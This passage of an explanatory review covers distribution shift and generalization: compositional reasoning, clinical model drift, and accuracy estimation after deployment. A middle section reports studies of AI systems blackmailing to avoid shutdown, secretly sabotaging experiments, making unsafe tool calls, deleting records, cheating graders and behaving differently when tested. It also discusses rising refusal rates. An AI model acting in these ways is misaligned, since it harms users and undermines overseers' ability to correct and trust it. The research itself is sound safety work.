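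The studies agree more closely on what to train on. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved those skills but rarely the ability to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also reports gains across several depths on a version of the string task.

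In a September 2026 study, He and colleagues compared training Qwen3-4B on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, with training it on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task. The gap was widest when the model had to work out several branches and then merge them. On these problems, the performance of the model trained on single operations quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

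Training on sequences improved performance only modestly when new problems required a skill missing from training, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem. A developer can therefore expect combined training tasks to help with new arrangements of known skills, but should teach a missing skill separately. Models may also learn some arrangements before others. Park and colleagues found that models learned to solve Countdown with balanced combinations of subtasks before they could handle deep, lopsided ones.

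### Small models and original proofs

Most of these pessimistic results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters or from smaller networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026, which have produced original mathematical proofs. A model can't copy a new proof whole from its training data, and a long proof requires many correct steps in a new arrangement. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore do much more than repeat solutions from training.

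Original proofs don't show that the small-model results are wrong, however. SCAN and the coloured shapes test combinations known to be missing from the training data. Outsiders often can't check which techniques and combinations a company's model was trained on, so they can't tell whether a new proof tests the same thing.

A model can also write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a wrong step need not spoil the final result. If a model completes a long task correctly only 12% of the time, ten independent attempts and a reliable checker give a 72% chance of finding at least one correct result. Most tasks lack this advantage. A robot that has put the cube on the wrong plate has already made the mistake, and a customer who receives a wrong answer doesn't see the model's other attempts.

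## Carrying trained conduct from chat into tool use and long tasks

A company can train a language model to refuse harmful requests in chat and separately train it to use tools, such as email or a trading system, on harmless tasks. Refusing to make a harmful tool call combines these two skills. If the training data contain no examples of such a refusal, they don't determine what the model will do.

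Models learn refusals and honesty from examples, so these behaviours, like other learned skills, can fail under distribution shift. In a failure of competence, the model can't do the task, as when an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong account. In a failure of conduct, the model can do the task but does something its developers trained it not to do, such as making a payment it would have refused to help with in chat. Failures of conduct can do more harm as models improve, because the model can still use its improved abilities when its restraint fails.

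*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in fictional office scenarios. In one run, GPT-5.5 was working on a company founder's laptop and sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved. It later deleted the spreadsheet line that recorded a $35,000 payment to the founder. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model evidently had the knowledge to spot the problem, so teaching it more about fraud probably wouldn't be enough.

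### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusals fail to carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, ordinary wording with tools, and wording that put more pressure on the model, also with tools. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful prompts. The tools could, for example, place trades, retrieve patient records or change grades. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or lacked a required approval.

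Their main measure counts only the requests that a model refused in chat:

failure to transfer = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

These are the results with ordinary wording:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
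| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but then made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those, or about 52%. The rate for the requests it had not refused works out to 62%, so a refusal in chat was only a weak sign that it would act safely.

Command R looks safest in large part because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

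Safety reminders in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, reduced failures by different amounts across models. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 23% for Mistral. The extra pressure in the third version raised the rate for only two of the five models, so most of the problem appeared under ordinary wording.

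Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They measured a signal linked to refusal, the average difference between a model's internal numbers for harmful and benign chat requests. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. In Gemma it prevented 90%, almost entirely in the same way. The signal might be useful for monitoring, but it affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

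The prompts with tools also mentioned those tools by name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. The researchers scored a single call without carrying it out, so it's unknown what would have happened over several steps. All five models are fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026. Llama's figures are especially uncertain because a later experiment in the same paper starts from an unsafe rate of 61% instead of 29%. Still, Cartagena and Teixeira found the same kind of gap earlier in the year.

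### Refusals in long tasks

An agent that has worked for hours also has a much longer input than a typical safety example. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied this by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to jobs from AgentHarm, a set of harmful and benign jobs that agents carry out with simulated tools. They used only jobs with detailed instructions that the models could complete without padding, so that any decline would come from the added text.

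With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10% in one place and about half its starting value in another. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

Both changes in refusal rate are hard to interpret as evidence about safety, because both models also got worse at benign jobs. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its refusals may have been failures to follow the task. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its score on benign jobs fell to zero, so it could not have been expected to complete the harmful ones either. A developer who looked only at refusal rates would have concluded that GPT-4.1-nano had become safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous.

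A small share of refusals came after the agent had started work. These late refusals are less useful than immediate ones, because the agent may already have collected private information or changed something. The study covers only four models, all more than a year old, and the services used to access them may have added their own filters.

### Anthropic's diagnosis

In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tested remedies.

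They considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded this behaviour by accident, other training might have spread bad habits, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. The great majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

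One hypothesis is that when training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including in science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in one scenario when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name.

Kutasov and colleagues also argue that if later training had caused the problem, more of it should have increased misbehaviour, but misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence because the experiment used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it barely tests whether training on coding, for example, had contributed.

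### Why reasons worked better than demonstrations

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the tests. Claude generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept only those in which the AI behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

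The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the example responses. They added instructions encouraging it to consider its ethical obligations, then removed the instructions before training. The AI did the right thing in both datasets, but it explained why more often in the new one. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

In another dataset, which was much less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For example, an engineer at a power company asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude goes through the considerations and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Claude has no tools in these conversations and faces no temptation of its own.

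| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the test, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data gave the same result as the larger set with about 1/28 of the tokens. This depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten as a last step to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

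Training on data close to the test improved the test score but not the results of a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The advice data produced the best overall score on an older version of that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on situations like the test. As with CLIP and drawings, test results predict behavior in new situations much less well once the training data resemble the test.

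Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before any chat training. With a large set of these, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

A further experiment used chat tasks from the safety training, with added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. The user's message stayed the same. Performance on the tests improved slightly but significantly faster during training. The system prompts were also made more varied, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement, but adding tool descriptions is easy for any developer whose safety data are all plain chat.

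The tests cover three kinds of scenario, and most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) when the training tasks themselves encourage it.

### OpenAI's negative result

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging experiment. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs make good choices, the second trained on the same number of documents in which AIs make bad choices, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

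On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version trained on neither. The version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples on one test of concern for human well-being, but worse on the blackmail test.

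The agentic tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on coding tasks that could not be completed honestly. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly. OpenAI hypothesizes that bad examples sometimes helped because reading about misbehaving AIs may have made the subject more prominent to the model.

### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments with documents look alike at first, since both used hundreds of millions of tokens of text about AI behaviour. But they differ in almost everything else:

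| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 or their base models | A model about the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | Discussions of the constitution, and stories | Articles and stories about an AI facing a choice |
| Later training | General chat data, then in one experiment reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and question answering, no safety training |
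| Main tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing someone | Secret rule-breaking, cheating on code |

Blackmail is the one test the OpenAI and Anthropic studies clearly share, and good examples helped in both. OpenAI's clearest negative results include cheating on code, a kind of problem that Kutasov and colleagues never expected their methods to solve. Anthropic's most efficient dataset, the ethical advice, consisted of chat transcripts with carefully written answers, which OpenAI didn't test. The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that stories about good AIs are not enough by themselves.

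The difference in later training may be the most important one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple account of how reinforcement learning changes behaviour. Each batch of training multiplies the weight of a behaviour by

e^(k · A)

where A is the behaviour's average advantage, meaning how much better it scores than the model's other attempts at the same prompt, and k is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose a behaviour starts in 1% of attempts and k · A is 0.05. After 100 batches its weight has grown 148-fold, and it appears in about 60% of attempts, if its advantage stays the same. A behaviour that brings no advantage stays at 1%.

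Training for harmlessness gives good conduct such an advantage, but training in mathematics does so only if good conduct happens to go along with right answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model, where a trait that the reward ignored rose or fell depending on how it correlated with what the reward measured. Training can't increase a trait that no attempt shows. Earlier training on documents may therefore matter mainly because it gives later training some good behaviour to reinforce. This would explain why the benefit lasted in Anthropic's experiment, but nobody has tested it by swapping the two companies' later training.

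### Learning the reasons before the examples

A model trained on examples of good behaviour can learn the wrong principle from them, because many different principles would produce the same examples. This is the underspecification problem from the first section. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the intended principle before training the model on any examples. They trained it on texts that discuss and explain a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

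In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical chats expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The two copies learned different values from the same chats. The first went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

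The more serious experiment used a spec about self-preservation. After midtraining, Qwen models trained on simple chats in which an AI followed the spec. The test made them email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by, for example, leaking company data. The table gives the rate of harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
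| Chats with written-out reasoning, no midtraining | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining and the chats together worked far better than either alone. In this case, conduct learned in chat carried over to tool use once the model had also learned the reasons for it.

Li and colleagues also compared specs and found that a bare list of rules did worse than the same rules with explanations or more detailed subrules. Models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

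The advantage of midtraining may not last in heavily trained models. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 on up to 80,000 chats with written-out reasoning, it did about as well without midtraining, though both versions scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them. The study covered only one form of misbehaviour and no reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

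### Rewarding good conduct in many fields

More recent work from OpenAI trains models directly for good conduct during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations that call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, while a comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

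The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not sources of the training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. It gained significantly on 30 tests and lost significantly on three, in the statistical sense. One of the tests it improved on measures deception in tool use, although the added data did not explicitly train good behaviour with tools.

To check whether the model had learned more than how to handle familiar subjects, the researchers trained another one with trait conversations about health alone. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, a large improvement but still a low score. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant gain, so the improvement came from the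 rewards rather than the subject matter.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, including the one on deceptive tool use.

This result is better than the one from OpenAI's midtraining experiment, and it fits the account above, because here the reward favoured good conduct. The researchers concede that their tests may share a common factor with the training, such as a general tendency towards honesty. If so, the tests differ less from the training than they appear to, but a developer would want to train such a tendency.

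### Variety may also favour reward-seeking

The work so far suggests that developers should make their training more varied. But more varied reinforcement learning may also encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever its users or developers intended. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model.

For example, suppose training makes 10,000 updates spread evenly across 100 kinds of task. A skill that helps with only one kind gets about 100 of those updates, while a strategy that helps with every kind can gain from all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds, the narrow skill gets only about 10, but the general strategy can still gain from all 10,000.

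In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even when it is very rare at the start. As a reader commented on *Physics of RL*, this requires that what the model learns about pleasing one grader transfer to other tasks more easily than the model can learn the skills for each task. Arguments of this kind have been mostly qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which should make such arguments easier to test.

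Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The training run included no safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. It was a course project on one model, but its code and data are public.

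The same reasoning applies to honesty, which also helps with many kinds of task if graders consistently reward it. This may have helped Jagadeesh and colleagues. But if training always rewards good conduct, an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically during training. They would differ only where the grader can be fooled or is absent. Varied training data should therefore come with tests in which doing the right thing would earn a lower score.

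### When a model recognises a test

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model's conduct then depended on whether the situation looked like a graded task. It cheated on other graded tasks, but it refused ordinary harmful requests as reliably as the normal model unless the researchers made it clear that they were grading it.

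This is a problem for every result in this section, because they all come from tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects nothing at first, the test gives 20%. If new training makes it suspect a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate falls to

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

although the model would behave no better in real use. An apparent success in safety training could come entirely from better recognition of tests.

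Lynch and colleagues looked for such suspicions in a scenario where an AI research agent disagrees with an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Those numbers are too small to establish a difference, but if anything the model behaved worse when it suspected a test. Recognising a test can therefore bias a result in either direction. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, so a transcript with no such remark is only weak evidence that the model took the scenario as real.

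Realistic inputs help somewhat. Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and their model improved on 14 of them. The average gain on the sixteen was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all the tests. The gain may have been smaller because the model recognized other tests as tests, which inflated its gains there, or because it had less room to improve on ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail scenario was published, so the models can't have read about it, but they could still have guessed that it was fiction.

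### A test that changes one thing at a time

Suppose a bank has an assistant that answers questions in chat and now wants it to move money and edit customer records. The bank could test whether its conduct carries over as follows:

1. Write 300 harmful requests and 300 benign ones on the same subjects, and keep anything similar out of the training data.
2. Put every request in each of the settings below, and keep the request itself the same.
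3. Connect the tools to a copy of the system with invented customers, and let each task run to the end.
4. Count refusals, unsafe responses and failed attempts separately, and note any unsafe step that came before a refusal.
5. Repeat the test after the last stage of training, since later training can change conduct.

Here are some invented results:

| Setting | Unsafe response to harmful requests | Benign requests handled correctly |
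|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 2% | 96% |
| Written as a work ticket | 3% | 95% |
| Work ticket, unrelated tools available | 4% | 95% |
| Work ticket, relevant tools available | 19% | 93% |
| The same, after 100,000 tokens of earlier work | 20% | 71% |

The format and the mere presence of tools make little difference. The failures begin when the assistant has a tool that can carry out the harmful request, so the bank needs training examples in which such a tool is available and the right response is to refuse or alert someone. It should include the reasons for that response in the examples and use different situations for the next test.

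The long history may have made the assistant more willing to do harm but less able to do it, even though length seems to affect only competence. If the assistant's ability on harmful tasks fell as much as on benign ones, it could complete only 71% of them after the long history. Dividing the unsafe rate by the ability gives 20% for the short tasks (19/93) and 28% for the long ones (20/71). A later version that copes better with long tasks could therefore be more dangerous. To test whether length has this effect without tools, the bank would need to add a setting with a long plain chat.

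The bank should also replay some real tasks, with customers' details removed, and check whether the assistant behaves as it did on the invented ones. Even if none of the 300 harmful requests led to an unsafe response, the true rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1%. An assistant that receives 1,000 such requests a month could then give up to ten unsafe responses.

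## Detecting shift and estimating accuracy after deployment

After a model is released, the correct answers for new inputs often arrive late or never. The people who run the model can compare the new inputs with a reference sample, usually the data from its last test, and estimate the model's accuracy from its outputs. They should then label some of the new inputs to check that estimate before deciding what to do. Some of the best evidence on this comes from medicine, because researchers have tested several clinical models after their release.

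### Clinical models after validation

The older evidence comes from testing models on external data, which was collected somewhere other than the training data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Of these, 70 did worse on external data than on internal data, and 21 scored at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the drop.

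The best-known case is the sepsis model mentioned in section 1, made by the software company Epic. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, which means that a random patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

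Epic's own figures were better partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The same patient record could therefore count as sepsis in one evaluation but not in the other. AUROCs also ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

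Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital shouldn't copy another's alert threshold. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

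Evidence on how a model changes over time at one place is scarcer. Most clinical AI tools never get a systematic re-evaluation, according to Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models:

| System | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
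|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (risk from scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. The slope b comes from fitting

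log odds of the outcome = a + b · (log odds that the model predicted)

A calibrated model has an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 1. A slope below 1 means that its predictions are too extreme. In the later period, system A had a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If both came from the same fit, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had a true risk of about 65%. A hospital that sends a team to everyone above a fixed risk would then be using the wrong cut-off, although the AUROC had fallen by only 0.04.

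Calibration usually worsened before AUROC did, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. In System D, however, AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the calibration slope was still statistically consistent with 1.

Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened as more input fields were missing and data arrived later. The decline was more closely related to these two changes than to changes in patient demographics. A hospital can count missing fields the same day with almost no effort, whereas sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days to arrive and confirmed diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks. The study covers four systems at one organisation and can't establish that missing data caused the decline.

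### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures the difference between two samples and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Such tests work badly on raw images or long patient records, which have too many variables. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore reduced each input to a few numbers before testing. Of the several kinds of features they tried, the class probabilities from a classifier already trained on the original data worked best overall.

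For each class, they compared the old and new probabilities with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

With ten classes there are ten tests, any of which can raise a false alarm, so each test has to meet a standard ten times as strict. The experiments used small images and mostly simulated shifts, so the methods may rank differently on hospital data.

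A simpler version counts predicted classes. The crude pneumonia classifier from sections 1 and 5, which flags everyone who coughs, flagged 108 of 1,000 patients before the outbreak and 180 of 1,000 during it. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proves that, under label shift, the predicted class frequencies change if and only if the true class frequencies do, provided the classifier responds differently enough to each class.

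Developers can also train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as they would to estimate importance weights. They train it on half of the inputs and test it on the rest. Without a shift, it should be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy of 55% on 500 test inputs would be statistically significant. The inputs it most confidently labels as new may show what has changed, such as the scanner.

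For language models, a monitor can score each prompt separately. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few learned concepts. The score rises when a prompt activates unusual concepts or when the representation fits poorly. On a set of exam questions, typing errors in 5% of the words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0% and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. In Llama, more concepts became active as the errors increased. Outsiders can't compute the score for a model they use only through an online interface, because they can't see its internal numbers.

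### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. At the usual 5% significance level, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap between cumulative distributions of about 0.19 when each sample has 100 inputs, but only 0.02 when each has 10,000. A hospital with many patients should therefore consider the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance.

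Even a large shift may not reduce accuracy. The pneumonia classifier was 90% accurate before the outbreak. If pneumonia has spread and its symptoms are the same, 100 of every 1,000 patients now have it. The classifier misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so it is still 90% accurate. Suppose instead that there is no outbreak and a new referral rule has sent the hospital more people with coughs, 8% of whom have pneumonia, as before. The classifier again flags 180 patients, but only 15 of them have pneumonia, and accuracy falls to 83%.

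The unlabelled data are the same in both cases: 180 coughs per 1,000 patients. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that if nothing is assumed about the classifier, unlabelled inputs determine its accuracy only when assumptions about the shift determine how likely each answer is for each input. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about the classifier or the shift.

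Concept shift can lower a model's accuracy even when the inputs don't change, for example if a hospital switches from billing codes to clinical criteria to define sepsis.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a detected shift is harmful by labelling the inputs that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. The model's accuracy on these inputs is not an estimate of its overall accuracy, because the most unusual inputs are not a random sample.

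### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates accuracy using the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 1,000 held-out images from the training distribution. The developers choose a confidence threshold that 900 of those images exceed, say 0.62, and run the model on 1,000 unlabelled deployment images. If 760 of these exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 76%.

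Some wrong answers are above the threshold and an equal number of right ones are below it, so the errors cancel out on the held-out data. ATC assumes that they also cancel out in deployment. Across the shifts that Garg and colleagues tested, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

But ATC's estimate could be badly wrong for the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. If a clinic used ink to mark harmless lesions, the classifier might be usually wrong but just as confident as before, and ATC would still predict 90% accuracy.

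### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When accuracies on old and new data follow the probit-scale line described in section 3, the rate at which two models give the same answer often follows nearly the same line. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, so developers can estimate the line from pairs of models and use it to predict accuracy on the new data.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 85% of held-out images and 69% of deployment images, and another pair agrees on 92% and 79%. The line through these points predicts that a model with 90% accuracy on held-out images will have about 76% accuracy in deployment. In practice, developers should use many more pairs. The method fails if the models rely on the same spurious feature, because they will then agree on wrong answers.

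### Results from ODP-Bench

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and a negative one means that worse models tended to get better estimates. These are some of the results:

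| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial damage) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (repeated data collection) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW (satellite images, new times and regions) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert (women who are ill) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

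Most methods did well on artificially corrupted inputs, which earlier papers had often used to test them. The agreement method's failure on Camelyon17 is unsurprising, since Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship there between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy on shifted data.

The last three datasets contain strong spurious correlations. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women, so models learn to confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu, Li and colleagues also tested five methods on separate classes of PACS, which had no strong spurious correlation, and the methods didn't fail in this way. PACS differs from CelebA in many other ways, so this is supporting evidence rather than a controlled test.

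These correlations measure how well a method ranks many models on one dataset. A method could rank them perfectly even if its accuracy estimates were all ten points too high. A hospital usually has one model and wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Instead of a single answer, a model can give a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Conformal prediction builds such sets from labelled examples that played no part in training:

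1. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
2. With 999 examples, take the 900th smallest score as the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This is true even for a bad model, though its prediction sets will be larger.

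The coverage guarantee can fail under covariate shift. Suppose the prediction sets include the right answer for 93% of day images and 63% of night images. On training data with 90% day images and 10% night images, coverage is 90%. For a customer whose images are half day and half night, coverage is 78%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects this with importance weights. For a new input x, the threshold is the smallest t for which

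Σ w(xᵢ) over examples with score ≤ t ≥ 0.9 · (Σ w(xᵢ) over all examples + w(x))

If no t is large enough, the set includes every class. This happens when x is so unusual that its own weight exceeds a tenth of the total.

The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent, the correct answers have not changed, P covers Q, and the weights are right. If the developers think 30% of the customer's images are night images when the true share is 50%, guaranteed coverage can fall by as much as 20 points, from 90% to 70%. Even with perfect weights, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, so a threshold that covers 98% of day images and 82% of night images satisfies it.

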